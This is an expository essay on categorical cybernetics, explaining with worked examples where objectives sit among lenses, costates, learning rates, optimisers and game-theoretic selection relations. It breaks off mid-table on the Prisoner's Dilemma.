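# Where objectives sit in categorical cybernetics: losses, costates and contexts

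## What is a costate, and what does it mean to close a system?

Categorical cybernetics is a branch of applied category theory that describes learners, game players and controllers as two-way processes, in which choices and predictions run forward and feedback runs back. Category theory, the mathematics of composition, treats a system as an arrow from one kind of boundary to another and studies what happens when one arrow follows another. Researchers in the field founded the CyberCat Institute, whose *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* takes cybernetics to mean “the control theory of complex systems”. The institute gives backpropagation, which works out how each weight of a neural network should change, as the best-known process of this two-way kind. Value iteration and Bayesian inference are others.

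Any model of an agent has to put the agent's goal somewhere. A thermostat's target temperature could sit in the thermostat, in the household's preferences, or in the head of the engineer who wired it. Categorical cybernetics usually puts the goal at an edge of the diagram. The modeller first describes how a system runs, leaving out what would count as running well, and then attaches a function from outside, called a costate, that turns each outcome into feedback. Losses, payoffs and rewards can all be costates, and "objective" is a neutral word for whatever in a model ranks outcomes or fixes the direction of improvement. Oddly, this arrangement makes an agent's goal a feature of its surroundings, which may be an insight into goals or just a modelling convention.

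The framework grew out of two lines of work from the 2010s. The first is compositional game theory, in which Neil Ghani, Jules Hedges, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn introduced open games, fragments of games that a modeller can join in sequence or side by side. Their paper *Compositional Game Theory* (2016) credits Jeremy Gibbons with noticing afterwards that part of their definition was a lens, a structure programmers already used. The second is *Backprop as Functor*, in which Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras treated a supervised learner as a composable piece, with separate functions for predicting, updating its parameters and sending a corrected input to the piece before it. Matteo Capucci, Bruno Gavranović, Jules Hedges and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel then brought learners and games under one construction. Their paper *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) describes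 open systems with “a control on the forward direction and an objective on the backwards direction”, and claims that this pattern appears everywhere in cybernetics.

### Lenses and optics

The basic part is the lens. Hedges (2017), in *Morphisms of open games*, defines a lens (X,S) → (Y,R) as a pair of functions between sets:

- forward, v: X → Y
- backward, u: X × R → S

The backward function takes both the original input and the feedback on the output. For example, let the forward function send x to x² and the backward function send x and r to 2x·r. If r is the rate at which some later quantity changes with x², then 2x·r is the rate at which it changes with x.

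Lenses began in programming, as a way to edit records. Riley (2018), in *Categories of Optics*, describes using a lens as zooming in on part of a structure, changing that part, and zooming out with the change in place. Programmers usually want lenses to obey laws, such as that putting back an unchanged part leaves the record as it was. Categorical cybernetics drops the laws and reads S and R as types of feedback. In a game, R holds utility, and Ghani and colleagues call S "coutility", the utility that one piece of a game returns to whatever came before it. In their example, you give money to a friend who knows about champagne, and he buys a bottle and gives it to you. The bottle is coutility from his side and utility from yours.

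Two lenses compose when the right boundary of the first matches the left boundary of the second. Given (v₁, u₁) from (X,S) to (Y,R) and (v₂, u₂) from (Y,R) to (Z,T), the composite runs as follows:

- forward: x ↦ v₂(v₁(x))
- backward: (x, t) ↦ u₁(x, u₂(v₁(x), t))

Feedback t enters at the far right, the second lens turns it into feedback for the middle boundary, and the first lens turns that into feedback for the left. For example, squaring can be followed by tripling, whose backward function sends (y, t) to 3t. The composite sends x to 3x² and sends feedback t back as 2x·3t, or 6x·t. With x = 5 and t = 1, the forward values are 25 and then 75, and the feedback is 3 and then 30, which matches the derivative of 3x² at 5 given by the chain rule. *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, covers the general result that in any setting with a suitable notion of reverse derivative,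 each function extends to a lens of this sort, and composition of functions carries over to composition of lenses.

Composing lenses causes a problem when their functions are random. The composite's backward function computes v₁(x) a second time, which is harmless if v₁ is an ordinary function, but a random v₁ might give a different answer the second time. *Categorical Models in Control Theory & Reinforcement Learning* (Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2025) explains that the output of a random forward step is not independent of what the step stores, and that lens composition ignores this. An optic solves the problem with an explicit store M, a forward arrow X → M ⊗ Y and a backward arrow M ⊗ R → S, where ⊗ means "side by side". The forward pass writes to M once and the backward pass reads from it.

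Riley calls M the residual and compares it to scratch space. A lens is the special case whose residual can be a copy of the input. By definition, optics that differ only in when a piece of processing happens are equal, so the residual is not quite a fact about the system. For example, the squaring lens could store x and double it on the way back, or double x on the way out and store 2x. Both descriptions give the same optic, and an observer at the boundary couldn't tell them apart.

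### Why a costate is just a function

The symbol 1 denotes a set with one element. The pair (1,1) is the trivial boundary, through which no information passes. A state of (X,S) is a lens from (1,1) to (X,S), and a costate of (Y,R) is a lens from (Y,R) to (1,1).

The forward function of a costate goes from Y to 1. Only one such function exists, so it carries no information. The backward function goes from Y × 1 to R, and pairing an outcome with the only element of 1 adds nothing, so a costate amounts to a function k: Y → R. A payoff table is a costate, and so is the rule that scores a temperature as minus its distance from 20 degrees. A state similarly reduces to a function from 1 to X, which picks out one element of X, such as a starting temperature of 12 degrees. Its backward function goes to 1, so it discards any feedback. Hedges's slogan is that states are points and costates (which he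 calls effects) are continuations, meaning functions that represent everything that happens afterwards.

The result holds for optics as well as lenses. An optic from (Y,R) to the trivial boundary stores something about the outcome in M, then computes feedback from what it stored. Moving the storing step to the backward side leaves a single arrow from Y to R, and Riley proves that these arrows correspond one to one with the costates. The matching result for states needs an extra assumption, that information can always be discarded (formally, that the trivial object is terminal). For random processes, Rodríguez Sakamoto notes, a state becomes a random variable and a costate becomes a rule that assigns to each outcome a probability distribution over feedback. The CyberCat Institute's *Build Your Own Open Games Engine Bootcamp*, a programming tutorial, implements the translation with a one-line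 function that turns any ordinary function into a costate and another that turns it back.

A costate's type, Y → R, does not make it an objective. A function from database queries to replies also has this type and feeds something back for every outcome, but it would be strange to call it a goal.

### Closing a system

So far there is nowhere for an agent to act. A parametrised lens adds a port for that. In the tutorial's notation it is a pair of functions:

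- get: P × X → Y
- put: P × X × R → S × Q

P holds the parameters, for example the weights of a network or the strategies of a player, and Q holds the feedback that returns to whoever chose the parameter. These lenses compose like ordinary lenses, except that the parameters accumulate. If a system with a P₁ port is followed by one with a P₂ port, the composite has a port for pairs of parameters, one from P₁ and one from P₂. Game theorists in this tradition call such a lens an arena, which describes how the game runs but leaves out the players.

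For example, a heater with settings 0 to 3 receives a room at x degrees and delivers it an hour later at x + 4p degrees, where p is the setting, so get(p, x) = x + 4p. The feedback r is a comfort score from whoever uses the room. The heater passes r unchanged to the left, to whatever process supplied the room at x degrees. It passes r − p up to the person at the dial, because each step of the setting lowers that person's score by one. So put(p, x, r) = (r, r − p).

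The system is open so far because it has no starting temperature and no score for its results. We close it by attaching a state on the left and a costate on the right. Here the state is the room's starting temperature, 12 degrees, and the costate is the user's score, k(y) = −|y − 20|, which is the negative of the distance from 20 degrees.

| Setting p | Final temperature y | Comfort score r = k(y) | Feedback at the dial, r − p |
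|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | −8 | −8 |
| 1 | 16 | −4 | −5 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 24 | −4 | −7 |

Only the first and last columns are still accessible from outside, and they form a function from P to Q. The same happens for every parametrised lens. Once x and k are fixed, the outcome is get(p, x), the feedback on it is k(get(p, x)), and the return at the parameter port is the Q-part of put(p, x, k(get(p, x))), where only p can vary. Closing leaves a lens from (P,Q) to the trivial boundary, which is another costate and therefore a function P → Q. This turns an objective over outcomes into an objective over parameters. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, a 2021 talk by Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, describes a closed arena as “an evaluation of strategies with rewards”.

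“Closed” is slightly misleading here because the parameter port stays open. The table ranks the settings if one assumes that more is better, but it doesn't select one. The 2021 founding paper has a purer case in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It places two bare decisions side by side and attaches the payoff function on the right. The resulting closed system is that same payoff function, with the prisoners' choices still undecided.

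Between the right edge and the dial the costate has travelled through the system, and there is a formula for the trip. For a lens with forward function v and backward function u, Hedges defines the pulled-back costate as

x ↦ u(x, k(v(x)))

which means: run forward from x, score the outcome, run the score backward. A modeller can apply this one component at a time. If a ventilator follows the heater, pulling the comfort score back through the ventilator gives a new costate at the heater's own right edge, and from there on the ventilator counts as part of the heater's surroundings.

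### Contexts

A system's context is the pair of a state and a costate that closes it. Ghani and colleagues describe the state as what happened in the past and the costate as what will happen in the future, with the whole future abstracted into one utility function. The heater's context is the pair (12, k). Hedges (2022), in *Emergent effects and contextual behaviours in categorical systems theory*, describes a context more pictorially as a hole that a system can fill.

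Contexts matter because an agent who reasons about its situation behaves differently when the situation changes. Ordinary composition, in which one works out what each part does alone and combines the results, can't account for this. Hedges lists reasoning agents alongside high-frequency electronics and cascading failures as cases where it fails. Open games avoid the problem by recording what a component does in every possible context.

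A separate state and costate are enough for deterministic systems, but when chance is involved the two may need to share something. Suppose tonight's weather affects both the thermometer reading and how cold people feel at a given room temperature. The reading and the score are then correlated, and a state and a costate chosen separately can't capture that. *Bayesian open games* (2019) therefore defines a context as a state and a costate that share a hidden residual, here the weather. In sets the shared part makes no difference, because the weather has one definite value and the modeller can write it into the costate. An essay from the CyberCat Institute (2024) shows that the residual version agrees with the definitions in use for both deterministic and Bayesian games. It starts from the same operation as the ventilator example, absorbing part of a system into its environment. *Cyber Kittens,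 or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (2021), an early attempt to generalise open games to other kinds of optic, also uses contexts to close systems.

It is unclear how widely the idea applies outside categorical cybernetics. Hedges ended the 2022 talk by asking for compelling examples, and the 2024 essay acknowledges still having none from outside the field.

### Three edges, and what sits inside them

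An objective could enter a closed system from outside at three places: the initial situation, the outcome and the parameter port. The slides for *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics*, the founding paper by Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, label all three for four applications.

| Application | Initial situation | Outcome | Parameter port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Training data | Loss function | Gradient descent |
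| Game theory | Prior | Payoff function | Choice of strategies |
| Variational inference | Prior | Data | Optimisation of parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | Environment | Environment | Policy optimisation |

"The goal is the costate" is at best a rule of thumb. The outcome column holds something that looks like an objective in the first two rows, but in variational inference, a way of fitting approximate probability distributions, it holds observed data. In reinforcement learning it holds an environment, which produces rewards among other things.

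The heater can have its objective at any of the three edges. At the outcome edge, the objective is the comfort score, and changing its target from 20 to 24 moves the best setting from 2 to 3. At the parameter port, the objective is the rule that turns the last column of the table into a choice. A person who wants the largest number picks 2, and a saboteur who wants the smallest picks 0, although the heater, the room and the score are the same for both. In games a selection relation states this rule, and in machine learning an optimiser such as gradient descent takes its place. The objective can also be part of the initial situation, though this is less natural. The state is then the pair (12, 20), where 20 is the target. The heater passes the target along, and the costate compares any temperature with any target. The table is the same as before.

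Part of the objective also sits away from the edges, in the heater's own backward function, which subtracts the fuel and so makes the dial's feedback r − p. If the charge rises from one unit per step to five, the last column becomes −8, −9, −10, −19, and the best setting is now 0. The user's score still peaks at 20 degrees and the person at the dial still wants the largest number, but the room stays at 12. Anyone who looked only at the costate would predict the wrong behaviour, because the person at the dial acts on the closed function P → Q, and the costate is only one part of it.

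### The other meaning of “costate”

The word "costate" has a different meaning in optimal control, the theory of steering a system so as to minimise a cost over time. There, a costate, also called an adjoint variable, is a vector that accompanies the state along its path. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the textbook version, in which the costate has as many components as the state, behaves like a Lagrange multiplier for the equation of motion, and solves a differential equation whose boundary condition is set at the final time instead of the initial one. Along an optimal path, the costate equals the gradient of the value function, a standard theorem that *On the Convergence of Jacobian-Free Backpropagation for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) restates. Roughly, it measures how much the lowest achievable total cost would change if the state shifted a little.

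Most machine-learning papers use the word in this sense. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) sets the adjoint variable at the last layer of a network and computes it backward layer by layer. This link between control and backpropagation goes back to the 1980s. The *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) uses “costate” for the sensitivity to the state that backpropagation carries through time, and distinguishes it from the gradient on the parameters. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) map the hidden states of recurrent networks to costates of the same kind. The categorical term has a different source. Riley credits “state” and “costate” to Samson Abramsky and Bob Coecke, who worked on categorical quantum mechanics, where a state is an arrow out of the trivial object and a costate is an arrow into it.

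The two meanings are connected. *Generalized Lens Categories via functors C^op→Cat* (2019) shows that every smooth map gives rise to a lens whose backward part carries cotangent vectors, which here are gradients. The earlier example, squaring followed by tripling, is a lens of this kind. Suppose the objective is to make the final number z large. The gradient of z with respect to itself is 1, so the costate at the right edge is the constant function z ↦ 1. (Capucci and colleagues put this same costate on the right of their diagram of a generative adversarial network, and remark that it is the usually invisible factor of 1 that starts backpropagation.) Pulling it back through tripling gives y ↦ 3, and pulling that back through squaring gives x ↦ 6x.

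Those are categorical costates, functions defined on every value the system might take. If the system runs once from x = 5, the functions take the values 1 at z = 75, 3 at y = 25 and 30 at x = 5. These numbers are the control theorist's costate, also called the adjoint variable. It is the categorical costate pulled back to each stage and evaluated along one path. A cost that accrues along the way would add a term to each backward function, and the relation would still hold. But the relation requires the feedback to be a gradient. A function from {won, lost} to prizes is a categorical costate with no corresponding adjoint variable.

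The confusion affects where readers think the goal is. In control theory, the objective is the cost function, and the adjoint variable is derived from it. A control engineer who hears that a system's goal lies in its costate will think of the adjoint variable, which carries information about the goal backward through the system. The categorical claim is instead about the function at the system's boundary where that information originates.

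### An account of goals, or a slot for them

One could read the whole arrangement as an account of goal-directedness, which usually means that a system's behaviour is well explained by its tending towards some outcome as circumstances change. The heater offers some support for this. If the fuel charge is back at one unit and the room starts at 16 degrees instead of 12, with everything else unchanged, the last column becomes −4, −1, −6, −11. The best setting drops from 2 to 1, but the room still ends at 20 degrees. The starting point and the score are attached separately, so one can test for a goal in this sense by varying the starting point while keeping the score fixed.

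One could also say that the framework supplies a slot for a goal the modeller has already chosen. Any function from Y to R fits, including a constant one. Ghani and colleagues say explicitly that outcomes need not be numbers and that nobody has to maximise anything. Capucci and colleagues go further, remarking in a footnote that agency belongs to the model of a system and not to the system itself. Their reason is mathematical. The heater's forward function, x + 4p, is an ordinary function of two inputs, and it becomes a system under someone's control only when the modeller chooses to draw one of those inputs as a parameter.

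The first reading is justified only if the placement of the objective rules something out or predicts something that the modeller didn't build in. The definitions alone do neither. Even the heater's steady 20 degrees came from our assumptions that the score peaked at 20 and that the person at the dial wanted the highest score.

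## Which part of a gradient-based learner is its objective?

Training a neural network is a good test of the idea that objectives sit at the edge of a system, because training clearly has an objective. In supervised learning, a network turns an input into a prediction, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights to move the prediction towards a label, the answer marked as correct. The loss function, which most people would call the objective, measures how far the prediction is from the label. If objectives are costates, the loss should be the costate.

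*Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021), the standard categorical account, builds a learner from a model, a loss, a learning rate and an optimiser. The costate is the learning rate rather than the objective. The learning rate is a small number that controls how far each update moves the weights, and most practitioners would call it a setting to tune, not a goal. The loss is an ordinary component between the model and the costate.

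### The four parts

A network is a function f: P × A → B, from weights and an input to a prediction. It becomes a parametrised lens when paired with a backward function, the reverse derivative of f, which takes a proposed change in the prediction and returns changes in the weights and the input. In coordinates, the reverse derivative multiplies the proposed change by the transpose of the matrix of partial derivatives. For a network with a single weight, f(p, a) = pa, a proposed change b′ in the prediction becomes ab′ for the weight and pb′ for the input.

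The modeller chose to subtract the fuel charge in the heater, but here f determines its own backward function. The model will carry any proposed change backwards, good or bad. As Cruttwell and colleagues point out, it can't learn on its own. It takes a change in the prediction as input, but the trainer has only a correct answer. It also returns a change in the weights, and the trainer needs new weights.

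The loss deals with the first of these problems. It is a second parametrised lens, which follows the model, and the label enters through its parameter port. Write b_p for the prediction and b_t for the label (the "true" value). Half the squared error is then

loss(b_t, b_p) = ½ (b_p − b_t)²

and its backward function takes a number α from the right and returns α(b_p − b_t) as feedback on the prediction and α(b_t − b_p) as feedback on the label. Treating the label as a parameter puts it on the same footing as the weights, which seems odd at first but becomes useful below. It also leaves room for a loss with learnable parameters of its own, as in adversarial networks.

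The model and loss together still have an open edge on the right, which outputs a loss of type L and needs a value of type L′ in return. A learning rate is defined as a lens from (L, L′) to (1, 1), so it is a costate and amounts to a function from L to L′. In ordinary training, this function is constant, with value −ε for some small positive ε.

That leaves the change in the weights, which the optimiser turns into new weights. The optimiser is a lens attached to the parameter port, so it is a reparametrisation. Its forward function passes the current weights to the network, and its backward function adds the proposed change to them. More elaborate optimisers also keep a memory between updates. Momentum methods, for example, store the previous step and mix it into the next one. In the Nesterov variant, the forward function also shifts the weights before the network uses them.

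### One update by hand

Take the toy network with weight p = 1, input a = 2, label 6 and learning rate α = −0.1.

| Stage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Loss | ½ (2 − 6)² | 8 |
| Costate | constant | −0.1 |
| Feedback on the prediction | −0.1 × (2 − 6) | 0.4 |
| Feedback on the weight | 2 × 0.4 | 0.8 |
| New weight | 1 + 0.8 | 1.8 |
| New loss | ½ (3.6 − 6)² | 2.88 |

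Each update multiplies the distance between the weight and 3 by 0.6, so the weight tends to 3 and the prediction to 6.

The 2021 paper gives the loss's two pieces of feedback in the wrong order when it defines squared error, although the update rule it derives later is correct. If code used the swapped pair in this example, the feedback on the weight would be −0.8, the new weight would be 0.2 and the loss would rise to 15.68. An extended version by the same group, *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024), keeps the wrong order. Gavranović's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), lists the prediction before the label, so its pair is in the correct order.

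The 2021 paper presents a Python library in which the user joins a model, an update rule, a loss and a learning rate much as in the diagrams. A classifier of handwritten digits trained with the library was about as accurate as the same model in Keras, a mainstream deep-learning library. This is good evidence that the decomposition is faithful to real training, but it doesn't help decide which part should be called the goal.

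### What the costate does with the loss

The number 8 in the table does not affect the update. The costate receives it, but would return −0.1 for any number. Adding 1,000 to the loss function would not change any update either, because the derivative of a constant is zero. With a constant learning rate, then, the learner uses only the slope of the loss. People watch the loss value to monitor training, but that happens outside the learner.

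This helps to reconcile the scheme with the slides by Capucci and colleagues, which put the loss function at the outcome edge. If one draws the boundary straight after the model, the loss and the learning rate both lie outside it, and together they form a single costate on predictions. Pulling −0.1 back through the loss, with the label held at 6, gives

b ↦ −0.1 (b − 6)

This function is positive below 6, negative above it and zero at 6. So the loss enters the costate only through its derivative. The heater's comfort score ranked all the settings, so the person at the dial could compare them. A learner using gradient descent never compares two outcomes. The objective reaches its weights only as a direction of improvement and a distance to move from their current values.

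Gavranović gives a technical reason for making the learning rate a separate part. The model and the loss both get their backward functions by differentiation. The learning rate is a costate, so its forward function goes to a one-element set. The derivative of that function is zero, so a costate obtained by differentiation would return zero for every loss. All the feedback in the table would then be zero, and the weight would stay at 1. Because the learning rate has to be supplied some other way, Gavranović calls its formulation "unsatisfactory" and hopes that a better theory of differentiation or of repeated learning steps will improve it. Still, the problem seems to tell us something about where objectives come from, since it shows that differentiation can carry feedback through a learner but can't start it.

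The size of the learning rate matters as well as its sign. In the toy example, each update multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − 4ε. At ε = 0.5 the weight alternates between 1 and 5 forever, and for larger ε it diverges. In both cases the system no longer tends to 6, even though the label and the loss haven't changed. Some optimisers remove most of this dependence. Adagrad divides each proposed change by the square root of the sum of the squares of all proposed changes so far, including the current one, and then multiplies by its own step size. On the first step, a proposed change of 0.8 becomes 0.8/0.8 and a proposed change of 8 becomes 8/8, so the weight moves equally far either way (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Making the costate ten times larger therefore makes almost no difference to such a learner, but changing its sign would still reverse the direction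 of learning.

### Costates that use the loss

A costate doesn't have to be constant. Cruttwell and colleagues mention the alternative α(l) = −εl, which makes the step larger when the loss is large, and describe it as adjusting the learning rate to the distance from the goal. Its effect is greater than that description suggests. Multiplying the slope of the loss by the loss itself gives the slope of half the loss squared, so this costate amounts to ordinary gradient descent on a different loss function. The two loss functions have the same minimum when there is one training example, but their minima can differ when there are several. Suppose the input is always 1 and three examples have the labels 0, 0 and 3. Small steps with a constant learning rate bring the weight close to 1, the average of the labels. Changing only the costate to α(l) = −εl, with the same loss function, labels and optimiser,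 makes the weight settle near 1.33, because large errors now count for more.

Training a Boolean circuit, which computes with bits, requires the value of the loss. Cruttwell and colleagues take the loss to be the exclusive-or of prediction and label, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. The loss's backward function copies whatever arrives from the right, so its derivative holds no information about whether the prediction was correct. The learning rate is therefore the identity function, α(l) = l, which sends the error bit back. Take a one-bit version of the toy network, with weight 0, input 1 and label 1. The error is 1, so the weight flips to 1. The error is then 0, and the weight stays at 1. A constant costate of 1 would flip the weight at every step, even when the prediction was already right.

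The definition of a loss map allows its outputs to lie in any object L, so they need not be numbers or even be ranked from better to worse. For circuits with several outputs, the 2021 paper uses a string of bits. Gavranović says that modellers still choose L ad hoc, and lists as an open question how much structure L needs for learning to work.

### Deep dreaming

The optimiser can be attached to the input instead of the weights. The model's backward function also returns feedback on the input, which ordinary training discards. Deep dreaming holds the weights of a trained network fixed and applies the optimiser to the input port. If one starts with a photograph of a landscape and the label "cat", each update moves the picture slightly towards whatever the network classifies as a cat.

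In the toy example, the feedback on the input is the weight, 1, times 0.4, so the input goes from 2 to 2.4 and the loss falls from 8 to 6.48. If the updates continue, the input tends to 6 and the weight stays at 1. The model, loss, label and learning rate are the same as before, and the prediction still ends up at 6, but the result is an altered input rather than a better predictor.

The diagrams make this easy to see because Cruttwell and colleagues bend the input wire upwards, so that inputs, weights and labels all enter at the top as parameters. The closed system is then a function that takes all three and returns feedback on all three. Nothing in it marks the weights as the thing to change. Putting the optimiser on the label would move the label from 6 to 5.6 and again bring the loss down to 6.48, without improving the network or the input. Engineers normally avoid this because of what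 they want from training, not because the mathematics of the closed system rules it out.

Deep dreaming in practice usually differs from ordinary training in its loss as well. Its users replace the distance with the dot product of the prediction and a label that is 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere, and they make the learning rate positive so that the product increases. The derivative of this product with respect to the prediction is the label, so the feedback at the output doesn't depend on the prediction, and no prediction makes it zero. With a label of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the toy network's input grows by 0.1 at every step, without limit. The label now selects which output to increase instead of giving a correct answer. Cruttwell and colleagues remark that cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers, seems more natural here, but they found no one who had used it for deep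 dreaming.

### Revisions before and after 2021

The four-part scheme corrected *Backprop as Functor*, an earlier paper by Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras that built the loss and gradient descent into the operation that turns a network into a learner. This required the loss's derivative to be invertible in one of its arguments. Gavranović notes that the condition excludes two common losses, absolute error and hinge loss, and that nothing in machine-learning practice calls for it. Making the loss a separate part removed the condition. So the placement of an objective had consequences in at least one case, since the wrong placement ruled out learners that work well.

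Changes in 2024 were small. Gavranović makes the learning rate positive and lets the optimiser subtract, which gives the same updates. Cruttwell and colleagues define separate optimisers for gradient ascent and descent. Crescenzi's (2024) survey, *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, adopts the four parts unchanged.

Spivak's *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) rearranges them more thoroughly. Each component can have a potential, a real-valued function whose slope drives the system, like potential energy in physics. The loss is a potential that compares predictions with labels. The learning rate moves to the weights, as part of a rule that converts slopes into steps, and the update subtracts the result. The toy weight still goes from 1 to 1.8, but the slope of the loss now supplies the initial feedback, so no separate costate is needed. Inputs and labels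 come from an environment, which may be a fixed dataset or may react to the feedback it receives.

The network can also have a potential of its own. Spivak's example is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. If the penalty in the toy example is half the square of the weight, the first update gives a weight of 1.7 instead of 1.8. Training then ends with the weight at 2.4 and the prediction at 4.8, although the loss at the output is still smallest at 6. The penalty plays the same role as the fuel charge in the heater example.

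Spivak proposes that preferences inside a system can concern its inputs and those outside it can concern its outputs. This fits the usual picture, in which the loss on predictions lies outside the network. The restriction is weaker than it sounds, because a potential on the network may depend on both the weights and the input, from which the prediction can be computed again. Such a potential can't depend on the label, because the label never enters the network.

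Spivak's setting also covers mechanics, where the comparison with potential energy makes it harder to find goals in the diagram. The same potential gives gradient descent if the system stores only its position, and something like a mass on a spring if it also stores momentum. With momentum, the toy weight starts from rest, climbs past 3 to about 5, swings back, and keeps oscillating without settling. Few people would say that a spring has the objective of reaching its resting length. If the potential is the objective, then both systems have an objective, but only gradient descent tends towards its minimum.

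### The choices that come from outside

The next table starts from the original update and changes one choice at a time.

| Change | First update | If the updates continue |
|---|---|---|
| None | Weight 1 → 1.8 | Prediction tends to 6 |
| Label 10 instead of 6 | Weight 1 → 2.6 | Prediction tends to 10 |
| Loss is label × prediction | Weight 1 → −0.2 | Weight falls by 1.2 per step, without limit |
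| Learning rate +0.1 instead of −0.1 | Weight 1 → 0.2 | Prediction moves ever further from 6 |
| Optimiser on the input port | Input 2 → 2.4 | Prediction tends to 6, with the weight still at 1 |

No single part of the learner is its objective, if the objective is what one must know to predict where the system is heading. The label and the loss determine which prediction, if any, is a resting point. The sign determines whether the system moves toward that point or away from it, and the port determines what gets updated. The person who sets up the training supplies all of these, and differentiating the model would not reveal any of them. Calling the learning rate "the costate" is correct, but in ordinary training it contributes only the sign and the step size.

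This learner is goal-directed in the sense of the previous section. Its prediction still converges to 6 if the weight starts at 10 or −50 instead of 1, provided ε stays below 0.5. Nobody set that threshold by hand, but it follows from the update rule, p + 2α(2p − 6), and can be derived without using lenses, so it doesn't show that the framework explains anything.

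## In a game, does the goal lie in the payoff function or in the player?

Unlike a learner that follows a gradient, a player in a game compares outcomes. Game theorists describe this comparison with a payoff function, which gives each player's payoff for each outcome, and an assumption about how players respond to payoffs, usually that each player tries to maximize their own. The payoff function is a costate, but the assumption about the players has no obvious place in the diagram, and categorical game theorists have put it in two places.

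### The original open game

Ghani and colleagues defined an open game from (X,S) to (Y,R) as a set Σ of strategies with three functions:

- play: Σ × X → Y
- coplay: Σ × X × R → S
- best response: X × (Y → R) → relations on Σ

For each strategy, play and coplay form a lens that describes how the game runs. The best-response function takes a context (h, k), where h is the initial situation and k: Y → R is the payoff function, and gives the good replies to each strategy. An equilibrium is a strategy that is a good reply to itself, so no player wants to change strategy. *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (2016) uses a simpler version, in which an equilibrium function E takes the context and returns the equilibrium strategies directly.

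The smallest open game with a choice in it is a single decision. A strategy σ is a function from observations to moves, play applies σ to h, and coplay returns nothing. E accepts σ in the context (h, k) when the move σ(h) maximises k. That condition alone specifies what the player wants. Ghani and colleagues impose “no conditions whatsoever” on the components of an open game, so a modeller can replace maximising with any other rule without changing play, coplay or payoffs.

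In the heater example, suppose the person at the dial can read the thermometer, so that a strategy σ assigns a setting to every temperature. Play sends h to h + 4σ(h), and coplay passes the comfort score back unchanged. E accepts σ if the setting p = σ(h) maximizes k(h + 4p) − p, which at 12 degrees means setting 2. For the saboteur, play and coplay are the same, but E accepts setting 0. E contains both the fuel charge and the person's attitude to the final number, and nothing in the definition separates them.

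E also tests a strategy only in the situation that occurs. A person who chooses 2 at 12 degrees passes, even if they would choose 3 at 20 degrees. To find out whether a strategy steers the room towards 20 degrees from different starting points, one has to check it in the context (h, k) for every h.

An open game of this kind doesn't record who its players are, either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Suppose both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other prisoner gets 0. Each prisoner gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so (D, D) is the only good reply to any pair of choices. Ghani and colleagues compare the dilemma with a game for one player, who picks a number from 1 to 4 and receives that number. There, 4 is the only good reply to any number. Each game has four strategies, one of which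 is the only good reply to all four, so the two games are equal under their definition of equality. They call this a technical consequence of the definition and point out that a finer one would distinguish the games. Still, no component of the open game specifies how many players there are or which choices belong to whom. In their work on game trees, Capucci and colleagues list this lack of an explicit player among the weaknesses of open games.

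### Taking the player out of the game

In 2021 Capucci and colleagues moved the motivation out of the game and onto the parameter port. This leaves the arena and a selection relation, which describes the player:

ε ⊆ Ω × (Ω → ℧)

- Ω is the set of strategies the player can choose from.
- ℧, an upside-down omega that they pronounce “coméga”, is the set of rewards the player can receive. It may differ from R. For the heater, R holds comfort scores and ℧ holds comfort scores minus fuel.
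- A function K: Ω → ℧ gives the reward that each strategy would bring.
- ε is a set of pairs (ω, K). A pair belongs to ε if the player finds ω acceptable when the rewards are as K describes.

Closing the arena with h and k produces K, and the old equilibrium function is now a consequence:

E(h, k) = {ω : (ω, K) ∈ ε}

If the heater starts at 12 degrees and a strategy is a setting, K is the last column of the heater's first table (−8, −5, −2, −7). The fuel charge is part of the arena, and the preference for larger rewards is part of the selection relation argmax, which contains (ω, K) when K(ω) ≥ K(ω′) for every ω′ in Ω. Only setting 2 meets this condition here, but in a tie every option with the top reward would meet it.

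Capucci and colleagues describe selection relations as an abstraction of a player's "personality" or "goals". "Personality" seems the better word for argmax, which specifies no particular aim and is the same relation whether the player's payoff function rewards comfort or damage. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, stresses that a selection function must give an output for every possible utility function, and calls this a hallmark of compositional game theory. A person with argmax at the port will aim for 20 degrees only once the arena and the payoff function produce a K that peaks there.

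Ghani also considers a less exacting player, who accepts any option whose reward is within some tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 3, the person at the dial accepts settings 1 and 2. An exact maximiser who works from slightly wrong figures behaves in much the same way. If each reward could be off by 1.5, settings 1 and 2 might both appear to bring −3.5, and the maximiser would accept either. Ghani proves that when the figures can be off by up to t, the options an exact maximiser might accept all lie within 2t of the true best, and if Ω is finite, they include every option within t of it. So an observer who sees only the choices may be unable to tell a tolerant player from one with inaccurate payoffs.

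### Two prisoners or one

To put two players in the same arena, Capucci and colleagues combine their selection relations with an operation called the Nash product. Suppose the first player chooses x and has the relation ε, the second chooses y and has the relation δ, and k pays them both. Write k_y for the first player's payoff as a function of x, with y held constant, and k_x for the second player's payoff as a function of y, with x held constant. Then

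ε ⊠ δ accepts (x, y) when ε accepts x given k_y and δ accepts y given k_x.

If both relations are argmax, the accepted pairs are exactly the Nash equilibria in which players don't randomise. Ghani writes this as Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax (his symbol for the same product) and concludes that Nash equilibrium is a derived concept. But the derivation depends on the product, which is already defined so that each player takes the other's choice as given.

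The table applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The middle columns show what each player would get by switching alone.

| Choices | Payoffs | First player, after switching | Second player, after switching | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
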